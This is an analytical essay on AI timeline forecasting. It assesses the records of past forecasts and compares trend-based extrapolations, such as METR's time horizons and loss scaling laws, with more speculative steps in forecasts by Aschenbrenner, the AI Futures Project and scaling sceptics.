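Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, though he gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Other claims are too vague to grade. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which doesn't specify a date.

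Early in 2025, Greenblatt made a case for very fast progress that year. By the summer, he thought growth had returned to near its historical average. METR's 50% time horizon more than tripled between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so he may have been early by less than a year.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted general AI by 2027, has a mixed record after two years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates two others as open and two as too early to grade.

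Forecasters also moved some dates later, as the AI Futures Project did for general AI during 2025 and Metaculus forecasters have done at times. Such a shift can mean that progress was slower than expected, but part of it comes simply from time passing. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts the median five years away. If a year passes without it, the median is still five years away, so the date has moved a year later even though the forecaster's yearly estimate has not changed.

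Metaculus forecasts can also change too little after new results. In 2022, a reader of *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that the site's predicted date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had barely changed after the result on MATH. AI reached the gold-medal standard three years later.

### How far the record can be trusted

Most forecasts with known results concern benchmarks, and the evidence on real-world effects is thinner and mixed. Forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Naam's comparison suggests that forecasts of how reliably agents do real work were far too high. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters in AI Digest's survey did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.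 A good record of forecasting FrontierMath scores is therefore weak support for a forecast about jobs.

The forecasts are also far from independent. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' one in 500. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four. The forecasters also influence each other. One participant in that tournament cited Steinhardt's MATH result as a reason not to underestimate progress. Cotra took third place in AI Digest's survey, and Lifland had taken part in Steinhardt's contest before he worked on *AI 2027*.

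People who forecast the next year well still disagree about the next few decades. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The expert panel's median date for general AI is 2050, if it arrives this century at all. Its members' low forecasts for 2026 are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but the record does not show by how much.

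A few years of accurate forecasts are also a weak test of a growth rate. If one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another every five, their forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.5 after a year, well within METR's margin of error for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6. After five years, they would differ by a factor of eight.

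## How to tell a trend-based forecast from a speculative one

A forecaster's record is a weak guide to a forecast with no close precedent, so readers also need to look at how the forecast works. A trend-based forecast extends a measured series under stated assumptions, and others can check it against later data, whereas a speculative forecast depends on a mechanism or a conversion that nobody has measured. Most well-known forecasts about AI combine a measured trend in one step with a guess in the next, so it is better to judge each step separately.

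### Six questions

1. What quantity does the forecast extend? A forecast of "AGI" may concern test scores, jobs or the whole economy. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.
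2. How far does it reach beyond the data, compared with the span of the data? Small errors in a growth rate add up. If a quantity takes 10% longer to double than the forecaster thinks, the forecast is 13% too high after two expected doublings and almost twice too high after ten.
3. What drives the trend, and can the drivers continue? A curve through past values contains no information about next year's budgets or the supply of electricity.
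4. Has the method predicted data that nobody used to fit it? A curve with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any past.
5. Has anyone measured the step from the extended quantity to the claimed outcome? Precision in the first step doesn't carry over to the second.
6. What result would count against the forecast, and by when? If no result would, its survival is not evidence for it.

### What extending a trend cannot do

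Sarma and colleagues see advantages in extending trends. The method starts from observed data, and forecasters can compare several trendlines and be more confident when the lines agree. But the method assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It is also unclear how loss and benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

A measure also becomes less informative once developers try to raise their models' scores on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. In one study that the review cites, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. Such scores could keep rising even if the models' ability did not improve.

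Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of signals used to forecast general AI. They consider three highly robust: growth in compute, growth in investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

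Two of the high ratings seem generous. The companies that invest most also make the boldest forecasts, as the review acknowledges, and forecasters influence each other, so neither signal is very independent. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers then checked and revised it. The researchers did not search the literature systematically, so the ratings are informed judgements.

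### Five forecasts compared

| | Loss of a planned training run | METR's trend extended to month-long tasks | Aschenbrenner: general AI by 2027 | AI Futures Project's model | "Scaling alone cannot produce general AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity extended | Loss | Time horizon | Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | Coding speedup, revenue and time horizon | None |
| Reach beyond the data | About 200-fold in compute for Chinchilla | About tenfold in task length | Three and a half years | Coding speedup from 2-fold to 20-fold | No time limit |
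| Drivers | Known inputs | Compute and better methods | Spending, chips and algorithms | The same, plus AI's own research | Shortage of text, limits of the method |
| Success on new data | Good | Growth was faster than the original trend | Good for the quantity extended | Missed the acceleration of 2026 | Poor for a plateau in pretraining |
| Is the step to the outcome measured? | No further step | Yes, for similar test tasks | No | Only partly | No |
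| What would count against it | A different loss | Horizons that stop growing | No such system by the end of 2027 | Milestones that fail to arrive | Hard to specify |

### The loss of a planned training run

A developer that has chosen a model's size and amount of training text can put both numbers into a scaling law to predict the model's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this successfully for Chinchilla, at a scale far beyond their experiments. This is the most clearly trend-based of the five forecasts, but also the most limited, because it covers only the loss.

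Predicting loss by date is riskier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a two-part fit to the losses that OpenAI published for its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the first line from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the second line gives about 0.12.

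The scaling law may still have held, since it does not include the date as a variable. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal. Extrapolating the new rate is no safer than extrapolating the old one was, because the new rate covers less than a year and the fit identified the break only after it had happened.

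### METR's trend and month-long tasks

METR's series covers nearly 15 doublings, from two seconds to 16 hours. Reaching a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, requires a little over three more. That is a modest extrapolation, although the date depends heavily on the doubling time used. The forecast is trend-based as long as the forecaster claims only that agents will complete half of 160-hour tasks similar to METR's.

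Sarma and colleagues write that if the recent acceleration lasts, agents could carry out week-long subprojects by late 2026 or early 2027, which could set off the feedback loop of automated research. The forecast about subprojects extends a measured trend, but predicting the feedback loop requires knowing how long a task AI must complete before it can automate research, and nobody has measured that.

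O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a looser conversion. They estimate that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every seven months and conclude that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right for task length, since six years contain just over ten doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into about 1,250 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work.

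A system that completes tasks 1,000 times as long is not necessarily 1,000 times as capable, and it is unclear what "1,000 times as capable" would mean. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, six years at 15 points a year would add 90 points, but only differences on that scale are meaningful, so the gain cannot be expressed as a multiple. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

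### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as better tools and longer reasoning.

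In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. By the end of 2027, he expected effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) to grow roughly as much as it had between those two models. That could bring a similar jump in ability, producing a system that can do an AI researcher's job. Millions of copies of it might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

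The first step, extrapolating the growth of effective compute, is trend-based and has held up well, since Epoch's data put that growth at 10.7-fold a year. The second step, converting effective compute into school ages, is much weaker. School ages are not a measured scale, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 provide only two intervals on it. If going from student to researcher takes a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute instead of a 100,000-fold one, the date moves from 2027 to 2029, even if growth continues at the same rate.

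Nobody had measured any AI-driven speedup of AI research when Aschenbrenner wrote. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026, about a doubling of the pace, is some evidence for the feedback loop, but a decade of progress in a year would require a tenfold speedup.

The part of the forecast that extended trendlines succeeded, although Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the whole forecast as an exercise in extending them. The speculative part is the comparison of models with schoolchildren. To its credit, the forecast gives a date, and it will have failed if no AI system can do a researcher's job by the end of 2027.

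### Inside the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of its model relied on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a serious weakness of that approach that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and they give the most weight to the speedup.

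The simple version of the speedup method has three inputs. U is the present speedup, U* is the speedup at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the time that U − 1 takes to double. The method subtracts one because a speedup of one means that AI gives no help. The remaining time is

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The doubling applies to the speedup minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table changes one input at a time, counting from mid-August 2026.

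| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | May 2028 |
| Present speedup of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present speedup of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |

The present speedup is partly measured, but the measurements disagree. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave a figure of 4, while the low end of METR's repeated trial with developers, which probably understated the gain, was 1.04. Kokotajlo chose a number in between.

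The doubling time has a weaker basis. In the surveys, the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project adjusts this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from the change in method. In estimating five months, Kokotajlo also deferred to colleagues whose impression was that growth was slower. The threshold of 20 is a judgement, since no company has yet reached the point it describes.

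The revenue method also combines a measured trend with a guess. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his inputs for the speedup method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

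### The November revision

METR's November study of Anthropic soon provided a test of the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the study to calculate that AI alone had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who made their most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

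The forecasters moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The whole team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027. In August the team had estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of its *AI 2027* scenario. In November it estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario.

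The dates in the new forecasts depend on the method. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending the speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the team keeps only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speedup, and a later date when those histories must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

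The February date deserves the least trust. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's earlier simulations would have reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November, so the method selects simulations with unusual settings. Those settings might be right, or the model might lack something that caused the real acceleration. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

The test depends on an uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up progress only 1.24-fold, and the case for such a large revision would mostly disappear. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

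All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That makes the technical claim clearer but harder to test, because a missed date won't show that the forecasting model was wrong if a government or company intervenes.

### "Scaling alone cannot produce general AI"

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general AI. This claim does not extend a measured trend. The best-measured part of their argument is about the supply of text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. That estimate is a trend-based forecast because it compares a measured stock with a measured rate of growth. For example, if the usable stock is ten times the size of today's largest training set and training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, the text will run out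 in about two and a half years.

The next step, inferring a limit on abilities from a shortage of text, is speculative. It assumes either that generated data and better methods can't make up for the shortage, or that models learn only tasks that appear in their training text. OpenAI's figures count against a plateau so far, and Raschka (2026) interprets them that way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But they don't refute the claim about scaling alone, because OpenAI credits research as well as compute for the faster fall in loss.

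The claim that scaling alone won't produce general AI is hard to test, because developers change their methods whenever they increase compute. If general AI arrives, a sceptic can always credit the new methods. One fair test would be to train a model with 2024 methods and 1,000 times the compute, but nobody has a reason to pay for that. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more practical test, checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, such as working out causes or completing long chains of reasoning. If sceptics named a test and a failing score in advance, their claim could be proved wrong.

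The same standard applies to anyone who predicts that a trend will soon stop. Every exponential trend ends, but that is no reason to expect it to end this year rather than in any other. A forecast of an early end should name the limit, measure how far away it is and explain why no substitute will get past it. When Pat Gelsinger warned about heat in processors in 2001, he named the limit and measured its distance but did not rule out a substitute, which chipmakers then found.

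### Waiting for a new paradigm

Some sceptics accept that general AI is possible but conclude that it must be far away, because they think it needs a discovery as important as the language model. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that such a discovery is needed, but disputes that this makes general AI far away. It dates language models and the transformer to 2017, nine years ago, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago.

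He applies the Lindy rule to the time since the last discovery of the same size. By this rule, an advance as large as the language model has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For one as large as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and about five. A sceptic who thinks a new paradigm is needed should therefore accept a substantial chance that it arrives in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

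This weakens the claim that general AI is too distant to worry about, but it doesn't support a forecast of 2027, since by the same rule the discovery is more likely than not to take until the mid-2030s. The history is also too short to test the rule well. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have given only a 21% chance that the wait would last until 2010.

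Alexander argues that although discoveries may get harder to find, the number of researchers has also grown. He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly because developers already have the computers, whereas they spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. This is plausible if the new method runs well on chips and data centres built for language models, but nobody can know that before the method is discovered.

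Finally, he makes the bolder argument that extending the current trend is the best forecasting method even if language models are a dead end. He thinks companies ignore alternatives because language models still improve with scale. If that stopped, he expects companies would try the proposals already available, lose a few months, and continue from where language models left off. No measurement supports his estimate of a few months or the opposing view that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which current systems cannot invent their successors and progress has to wait for a human insight.

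### When a rough extrapolation beats a causal story

A forecast based on an incomplete explanation of a trend can be worse than a plain extrapolation, which critics often fault for lacking an explanation. A forecaster who lists the known causes of a trend can usually see how each will run out, but can't list replacements that nobody has found. In 2023, someone who attributed all progress to larger pretraining runs could have calculated when text and money would run short, but would have missed reasoning models. Companies will look for such replacements as long as they have strong reasons to keep improving a product, and a plain trendline reflects their past success at finding them.

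A causal model also contains more numbers that can be wrong. In Cotra's biological anchors, one mistaken growth rate moved the answer by about a decade. Scenarios have a similar problem, because each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story happens, however convincing it sounds. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even if any one of them is unlikely.

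Plain extrapolation can also fail badly. Spain's economy grew by more than 3% a year on average in the decade before 2008. If it had kept growing at 3%, it would have been about a third larger by 2018, but it did not regain its 2008 size until 2017. An economist who knew how much of the growth came from credit and house building had good reason to doubt that it would continue. Nobody has a fair sample of trends that would show how often extending a trend predicts better than reasoning from its causes.

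A rough extrapolation deserves more trust when it extends a long data series only a short way, when many causes contribute to the trend, and when the rival explanation depends on guessed numbers. Extending METR's trend by three doublings meets the first two conditions. An explanation deserves more trust when it identifies a single limit and measures the distance to it. A line through OpenAI's earlier losses and the AI Futures Project's detailed explanatory model both missed the acceleration of 2026.

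A trend can also last because people believe in it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a schedule for the chip industry, and companies invested to keep up with it. Expectations of better AI may also attract the money that pays for the next model. Such a trend could last longer than a purely technical forecast would predict, or end early if investors lose confidence.

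### Planning for a speculative forecast

A speculative forecast may still be true, and it can be worth acting on even at a low probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AI research became fully automated in 2027. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of full automation that year is above 2%, so Lifland and Mowshowitz could disagree about the date and still agree on the precaution. A $30 billion precaution against the same damage would need a chance above 60%, so their disagreement would matter to that decision.

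Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely either is. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

Planners can also decide in advance which results would make them reconsider. The RAND review suggests two: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe now, because METR's original tests are unreliable above 16 hours and most of the data on automated research belongs to the companies doing it.
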